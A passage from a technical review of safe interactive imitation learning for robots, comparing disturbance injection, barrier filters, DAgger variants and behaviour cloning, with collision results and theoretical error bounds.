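For a simulated wheeled robot, raising the maximum from 20% to 60% of the steering range cut the novice's collision rate from 19% to 7%. The novice's successful runs had about a 6% higher cost. Random noise, including DART's, didn't improve safety on this task.

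A person then flew a real drone around cylindrical obstacles to provide demonstrations. In 20 test flights over four obstacle layouts, the cloned novice collided 11 times and SAFE-GIL's novice never collided. The true collision rate of SAFE-GIL's novice could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

SAFE-GIL doesn't guarantee safety during data collection or deployment. Ciftci and colleagues vary the strength of the disturbance partly because applying it at full strength at every step could bring the robot too close to failure, and they acknowledge that the expert may be unable to correct for a strong disturbance. They don't report collisions during the demonstrations. They suggest running a safety filter during collection for moments when the expert can't recover, but they didn't test this.

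Computing $V$ on a grid also becomes impractical beyond five or six state variables. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, instead find the disturbance by simulating hundreds of possible futures at each step, which requires a simulator but no equations of motion. On a simulated four-legged robot, their novices collided less often than those trained with DART. On a simulated racing car, DAgger did worse than cloning because the scripted expert gave poor, overly aggressive labels in states far from its usual path.

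For their drone, the expert flew only in simulation, so a failed recovery during data collection posed no physical danger. On the real drone, their trained novice still failed 3 of 12 flights, while the behavior-cloned novice failed 9.

### Guarantees for collection and for deployment

If a safety filter runs during collection, a novice could in principle drive freely inside the safe set while the expert labels the states the novice reaches. The safety guarantee no longer holds when the novice drives without the filter.

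*CBF-RL* (2025) trained reinforcement learning policies behind a barrier filter, which kept them safe during training. Policies trained with the filter alone did much worse once it was removed, but adding a safety term to the reward produced policies that reached the goal without it. Imitation learning has no such reward, so the novice would have to learn caution from the expert's labels near the edge of the safe set.

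According to Ciftci and colleagues, *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) applies a barrier filter to the expert controller. If the filter is valid, the expert's actions during collection are safe. Ciftci and colleagues object that modifying the expert can interfere with the task. The novice's safety afterwards depends on how closely it copies the filtered actions.

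*Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves a condition for deployment. A learned controller inherits the safety of the controller it imitates if its prediction error is at most

$$\epsilon \leq \frac{\delta_{\min}}{L_{\psi} L_{\mathcal{M}}}$$

where $\delta_{\min}$ is the safety margin and the two constants in the denominator limit how much a prediction error can reduce it. If the margin is 0.5 and the constants multiply to 10, the error may be at most 0.05. A low average error isn't enough, because one large error beside a wall can use up the whole margin. This theorem doesn't cover a novice that drives during collection before it meets the bound.

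*Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* (2022) addresses safety during data collection, although it trains a barrier function rather than an imitation policy. The controller uses the partly learned barrier and regularly simulates its future states. If the simulation predicts an unsafe state, the program records that state as an example and a model-predictive controller takes over. The system can learn about failures this way without entering unsafe states. The same arrangement could protect a novice, but it wouldn't prevent failures that the model doesn't predict.

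### What each method has to know

The methods differ in how much information they require before collection starts:

| Method | Model of the dynamics | Known unsafe states | Full state during collection | Formal safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | No | No | No | None |
| Policy-Calibrated DAgger | Simulator, to set the noise | For its programmed takeovers | For its programmed takeovers | None |
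| PLATO | Rough | Yes, as a cost | Yes | None |
| SAFE-GIL | Approximate | Yes | Yes | None |
| Barrier filter | Accurate, or with known error limits | Yes | Yes | While it runs |

EnsembleDAgger's doubt test and conformal coverage need none of this information, but neither measures how close the robot is to failure.

SAFE-GIL needs only an approximate model because a poorly aimed disturbance still produces useful data, but model errors in a filter can cause a crash. Ciftci and colleagues tested both uses with the same drone model, which assumed that the drone tilts the instant it receives a command. The disturbances worked well, but when a filter based on that model protected the cloned novice, the drone still collided in 40% of flights through one layout because the real drone responded with a delay.

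The full state is easier to provide during data collection than afterwards. A laboratory can track a drone with motion-capture cameras, and a test track can have precise positioning. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, Ciftci and colleagues' filter kept the cloned novice on the runway when the filter received the aircraft's true position. When the filter had to estimate the position from camera images, it intervened too little and too late, and the aircraft left the runway almost as often as it did without a filter.

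## Whether interaction is worth its risk compared with behaviour cloning (2017 to 2026)

Letting a partly trained novice act is worth the risk only if the resulting data teach it more than ordinary demonstrations would. DAgger's linear bound and early experiments seemed to show that they do, but later results are mixed. Behaviour cloning can do just as well with a flexible novice or a suitable loss function. Interaction still has a large advantage where small errors grow quickly, or where labels are hard to obtain and mistakes are easy to undo.

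### Sampling around the expert or around the novice

In the study where ten people taught a robot arm to separate objects, Laskey and colleagues call the two approaches *human-centric* and *robot-centric* sampling. In human-centric sampling, the expert performs the task, as in behaviour cloning. In robot-centric sampling, the novice performs the task and the expert labels the states it reaches, as in DAgger with $\beta = 0$.

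Researchers suspected that DAgger's early advantage depended on simple novices, and tested this in 100 grid worlds of 15 by 15 squares. Each had one goal worth 10 points and some squares with a 10-point penalty. Moves went in an unintended direction 16% of the time, and a planning program served as the expert. When the novice was a linear classifier, DAgger did better than behaviour cloning, although neither reached the expert's score. When the novice was a decision tree with a depth of 100, both methods reached that score equally fast. Corrupting 30% of the labels slowed both down by a similar amount.

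A likely explanation is that a deep tree can store a separate action for every square, so it doesn't have to trade accuracy between squares. A linear classifier does, and robot-centric data identify which squares matter in its own runs.

But a simple novice doesn't always gain from interaction. In a second simulation, a moving point had to reach the centre of a plane. The point was four times as heavy in one far corner, so the expert had a different formula for that corner, but the novice could learn only one linear formula. The expert's demonstrations never entered the corner, so one formula fitted them all and the cloned novice matched the expert. Under robot-centric sampling, the novice strayed into the corner, and no single formula fitted the labels from both regions. The better method therefore depends on whether the novice can represent the expert's behaviour in the states that each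 method adds to the data.

Robot-centric sampling can converge to the wrong policy even with unlimited data. Laskey and colleagues prove this with a task of three left-or-right decisions and a novice that must always go left or always go right. The expert starts by going left. One time in four it slips to the right-hand side, where right is the correct choice from then on. Otherwise, it keeps going left. A novice that always goes left averages half a mistake per run, and one that always goes right averages one.

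DAgger can get stuck if it starts from a single demonstration in which the expert slipped. Two of the three labels are "right", so the novice always goes right. Every later run produces the same three labels, and the novice never changes. DAgger gets stuck this way a quarter of the time with one initial demonstration, and about 0.4% of the time with four. Behaviour cloning recovers from the same bad start because most later demonstrations go left. DAgger's theorem still holds, since it compares the novice only with the best policy for the states in the dataset.

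In the robot arm study, data from the robot's own attempts also seem to have been harder to learn from. Policies trained partly on these attempts had an average arm-extension error of 3.4 mm on held-out examples, compared with 2.1 mm for policies trained on demonstrations alone. Each policy was tested on examples from its own kind of data, so the gap could come from harder states, less consistent labels or both.

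Laskey and colleagues compared the methods using equal numbers of runs, not equal amounts of human time. Participants labelled the robot's attempts from half-speed video, so labelling each attempt took at least twice as long as the attempt itself. With equal human time, the demonstrations would probably have had an even larger advantage.

### Cloning without a penalty for longer runs

Behaviour cloning also has a better guarantee than the quadratic bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Foster, Block and Misra, analyses cloning with the *logarithmic loss*. The novice assigns a probability to every possible action, and training minimises

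$$\sum_{j} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_j \mid s_j)}$$

over the expert's recorded actions. If the novice gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, that step adds 0.11 to the loss. If it gave only 0.01, the step adds 4.6.

Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies. After $n$ complete demonstrations, the cloned novice satisfies

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \leq J(\pi^*) + 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

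with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the highest possible total cost of a run. The horizon $T$ doesn't appear. If the only cost is 1 for a crash, then $R = 1$, and $J$ is simply the probability of crashing. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the novice's crash probability is at most 8.5 percentage points above the expert's, whether a drive lasts ten seconds or an hour. If every step can cost 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly.

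The $T^2\epsilon$ bound remains true. It starts from $\epsilon$, the share of *steps* on which the novice errs, whereas the newer analysis uses the share of *runs* in which the novice departs from the expert at least once. Call this share $\rho$. Until the first departure, the novice and the expert visit the same states. After it, the damage is at most $R$, so the extra cost is at most $R\rho$. Two novices with the same $\epsilon$ can have very different values of $\rho$, as in this example with $T = R = 100$:

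| | Errs on the first step of every run | Errs on every step of one run in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step, $\epsilon$ | 1% | 1% |
| Share of runs with an error, $\rho$ | 100% | 1% |
| $T^2\epsilon$ | 100 | 100 |
| $R\rho$ | 100 | 1 |

Demonstrations limit $\rho$ because they rule out candidates that often depart from the expert. For example, a deterministic candidate that departs from the expert in 5% of runs has a probability of $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.0035%, of agreeing with 200 demonstrations at every step. With 1,000 such candidates, the probability that any of them agrees with all the demonstrations is at most 3.5%. A bad candidate has more chances to err in a longer run, but longer demonstrations also contain more steps that can reveal its errors.

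The result requires using the same policy at every step, as is normal with a neural network. With a separate policy for each step, as in forward training, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, and interaction can again give a better guarantee if mistakes are recoverable. Learning from a stochastic expert is also harder, and may take on the order of $T^2$ demonstrations, with or without interaction, when the cost can be 1 at every step.

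The assumption that the candidates include the expert is the most doubtful one on a robot. If the expert knows the car's exact position and the novice has only a camera image, perhaps no candidate can match the expert. The bound for cloning that minimises the number of wrong actions then includes a term of order $RT\epsilon_{\min}$, where $\epsilon_{\min}$ is the lowest error rate per step that any candidate achieves, and this term brings back the penalty for longer runs.

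Interaction doesn't necessarily solve this problem either. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road with a cliff on each side and a longer, safe road. The expert takes the short road, but none of the candidate policies can drive it without falling. AggreVaTe, which learns from the expert's future costs, still chooses the narrow road because those costs are low there. The novice eventually falls off, even though it could have learned to drive the safe road.

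Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on the log-loss guarantee for every task. Their example has two states, two actions and two candidate policies. The expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of at most 1, yet every method's expected extra cost is at least proportional to $T/n$. Interaction can fail to help if, for example, the novice needs to learn how the expert drives in snow and it snows on one drive in a thousand, because letting the novice drive doesn't make it snow more often.

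Interaction helps a great deal in another of their examples, which has only two decisions. The expert makes the first decision at random, in a pattern that takes a huge number of demonstrations to copy. The second decision can correct whatever the first one did. Cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can get the first decision wrong and quickly learn to correct it.

Foster and colleagues tested behaviour cloning on runs of different lengths, with rewards scaled so that longer runs weren't worth more. The performance gap between novice and expert didn't grow noticeably with length on a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but it did on a task that involved closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert's policy, which has to be more complex for longer sequences.

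### Continuous actions and errors that multiply

The log-loss guarantee for a deterministic expert works when the novice can choose exactly the same action as the expert. This is possible with a few buttons but practically impossible with a steering wheel. If the expert steers 2 degrees and the novice steers 2.001, the novice has departed from the expert, so $\rho$ is 1 and the bound $R\rho$ is useless.

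Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such tiny differences can grow exponentially. They illustrate the difficulty with a system whose state is a single number:

$$x_{t+1} = \xi\, b\, x_t + a_t$$

Here $b$ is greater than 1, and $\xi$ is either 1 or −1. Suppose the expert knows $\xi$ and would cancel any deviation at once, but its recorded runs all stay at $x = 0$ with $a = 0$. The data then contain no information about $\xi$. Near zero, a smooth novice acts roughly like $a = kx$, which multiplies its deviation by $k + b$ or $k - b$ at every step, depending on $\xi$. Whatever $k$ is, at least one of these factors has absolute value $b$ or more. With $b = 1.1$ and $k = 0$, a deviation of 0.001 grows to 0.12 after 50 steps and 13.8 after 100.

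A single label at $x = 0.001$ would solve the problem, because the expert would choose $-0.0011$ if $\xi = 1$ and $0.0011$ if $\xi = -1$. Interaction provides this label as soon as the novice drifts. Similarly, a novice that has only seen a trailer reverse in a perfectly straight line has no data on which way to steer when the trailer starts to swing.

The main theorem covers systems that look much safer, in which deviations die away both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. Even so, a smooth, deterministic novice that copies the expert in the recorded states can amplify deviations in states that the data don't cover. For any learning method that produces such a novice from demonstrations alone, some problem in the family makes the error in use grow at least in proportion to $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 at $T = 100$. If the system is unstable without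 control and has enough state variables, the factor can reach $2^T$, and no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid it.

In a simulation of the stable version, the cloned novice's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error in use rose. Random actions did better than every trained policy because the system settles by itself. Diffusion policies did better than an ordinary network, and improved further with *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. This gives the system time to settle before the next decision.

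Another remedy keeps the expert in control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert reliably brings the system back. In the example with the unknown $\xi$, adding small random disturbances to the expert's commands, as DART does, would produce states such as $x = 0.001$. The expert's next action would then reveal $\xi$ without the novice acting.

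This alternative matters because the systems in which cloning fails worst are also dangerous for a novice to practise on. If a deviation doubles at every step, 1 millimetre becomes about 1 metre in ten steps. At ten decisions per second, a supervisor would have one second to notice and correct the deviation.

### Paying for each label

Foster and colleagues count complete runs in which the expert labels every step. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels, which changes how interaction compares with behaviour cloning. In each round of their method, STAGGER, the novice performs a run, the expert labels one randomly chosen state from it, and the novice learns from that label before the next run. If the expert labelled the whole run, many of the labels would correct mistakes that the novice might no longer make after learning from the first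 few.

With $N$ labels and $B$ candidate policies, one of which is the deterministic expert, the extra cost is at most

$$uT\,\frac{\log B + 2\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. As in DAgger's theorem, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. Suppose an interactive label costs $C$ times as much as one step of an ordinary demonstration. The same budget then buys $CN/T$ complete demonstrations, and the log-loss bound for cloning is of order $RT\log B/(CN)$. Interaction has the better guarantee if $C$ is much smaller than $R/u$.

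On a 100-step drive where every step can cost 1, $R = 100$. If the road is open and the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 1, then $u = 1$ and $R/u = 100$, so interaction has the better guarantee even if a label is ten times as expensive as a demonstrated step. Beside an unguarded drop, $u$ approaches 100 and $R/u$ approaches 1. Interactive labels have no advantage there even at the same price, and collecting them means letting the novice drive beside the drop.

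Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots, with runs of 1,000 steps and trained neural networks as experts. It matched or beat cloning with half as many labels on several tasks. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. Such a network can label any isolated state instantly and consistently, whereas the participants in the robot arm study struggled to reproduce even their own actions.

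STAGGER saves labels by having the novice act for many more steps. If each 100-step run stops at the randomly chosen state, collecting 10,000 labels takes 10,000 runs and about 500,000 steps with the novice in control, whereas cloning gets as many labels from 10,000 steps with the expert in control. A robot that breaks once in every thousand runs would break about ten times while collecting the interactive data, and the cost $C$ doesn't include the repairs.

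Li and Zhang also propose a hybrid, WARM-STAGGER, which collects ordinary demonstrations and rules out every candidate policy that contradicts them before letting the novice act. Its guarantee is not much worse than that of either data source alone, and on one task they construct, it needs a much smaller labelling budget than either. They designed it to save labels, but starting with demonstrations should also keep the least competent novices from controlling the robot.

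### Corrections and extra demonstrations in practice

On real robots, people usually correct the novice by taking over, so they provide labels in short stretches instead of one at a time. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared such corrections with additional demonstrations. Their robot has two arms and two hands with 20 joints each, and its tasks include turning a marker in one hand and writing with it. Training started with 200 demonstrations per task. On four tasks, adding corrections to reach totals of 250 and 300 episodes produced better policies than adding the same number of demonstrations.

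Collecting the same number of episodes can take more human effort with corrections than with ordinary demonstrations. Before each correction, the robot moves back to a position from before the failure, and the operator matches their own hand pose to the robot's. Control of the robot's hand then passes to the operator over two seconds. Without these steps, the hand could jump at the handover, and the recording would begin with the operator realigning the fingers instead of fixing the mistake. But the steps add time, and someone also has to watch the robot until it fails.

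Another option is to watch the novice fail and then record new demonstrations from similar starting positions. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (CR-DAgger, 2025) compared this with full takeovers and with its own gentler corrections on two tasks involving a lot of contact. The gentler corrections, combined with a residual policy, gave the best results. The paper argues that new demonstrations can miss when a correction is needed and may differ from how the robot already performs the task. Collecting new demonstrations this way doesn't remove the risk either, because the novice first has to act badly enough for someone to see what goes wrong.

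Corrections can also teach robots to make recovery movements they don't need. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) counts these movements in robots trained with HG-DAgger, in ten successful runs for each combination of four tasks and three amounts of initial demonstrations. Robots trained on takeovers that came after a mistake made 214 unnecessary recoveries, or about 1.8 per run, compared with 21, or about one every six runs, when people had stepped in before the mistake. Early takeovers therefore gave cleaner training data, and they should also make collection safer. The count leaves out failed runs, in which unnecessary movements may have done more harm.

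The driving experiments by Peng and colleagues allow a rough comparison of HG-DAgger and behaviour cloning on both supervised time and crashes. In MetaDrive, HG-DAgger took more of the human's time than plain demonstrations and led to more crashes in total, without producing a better driver. In CARLA, the policy trained with HG-DAgger succeeded more than twice as often as the behaviour-cloned one, a large gain to weigh against the risk.
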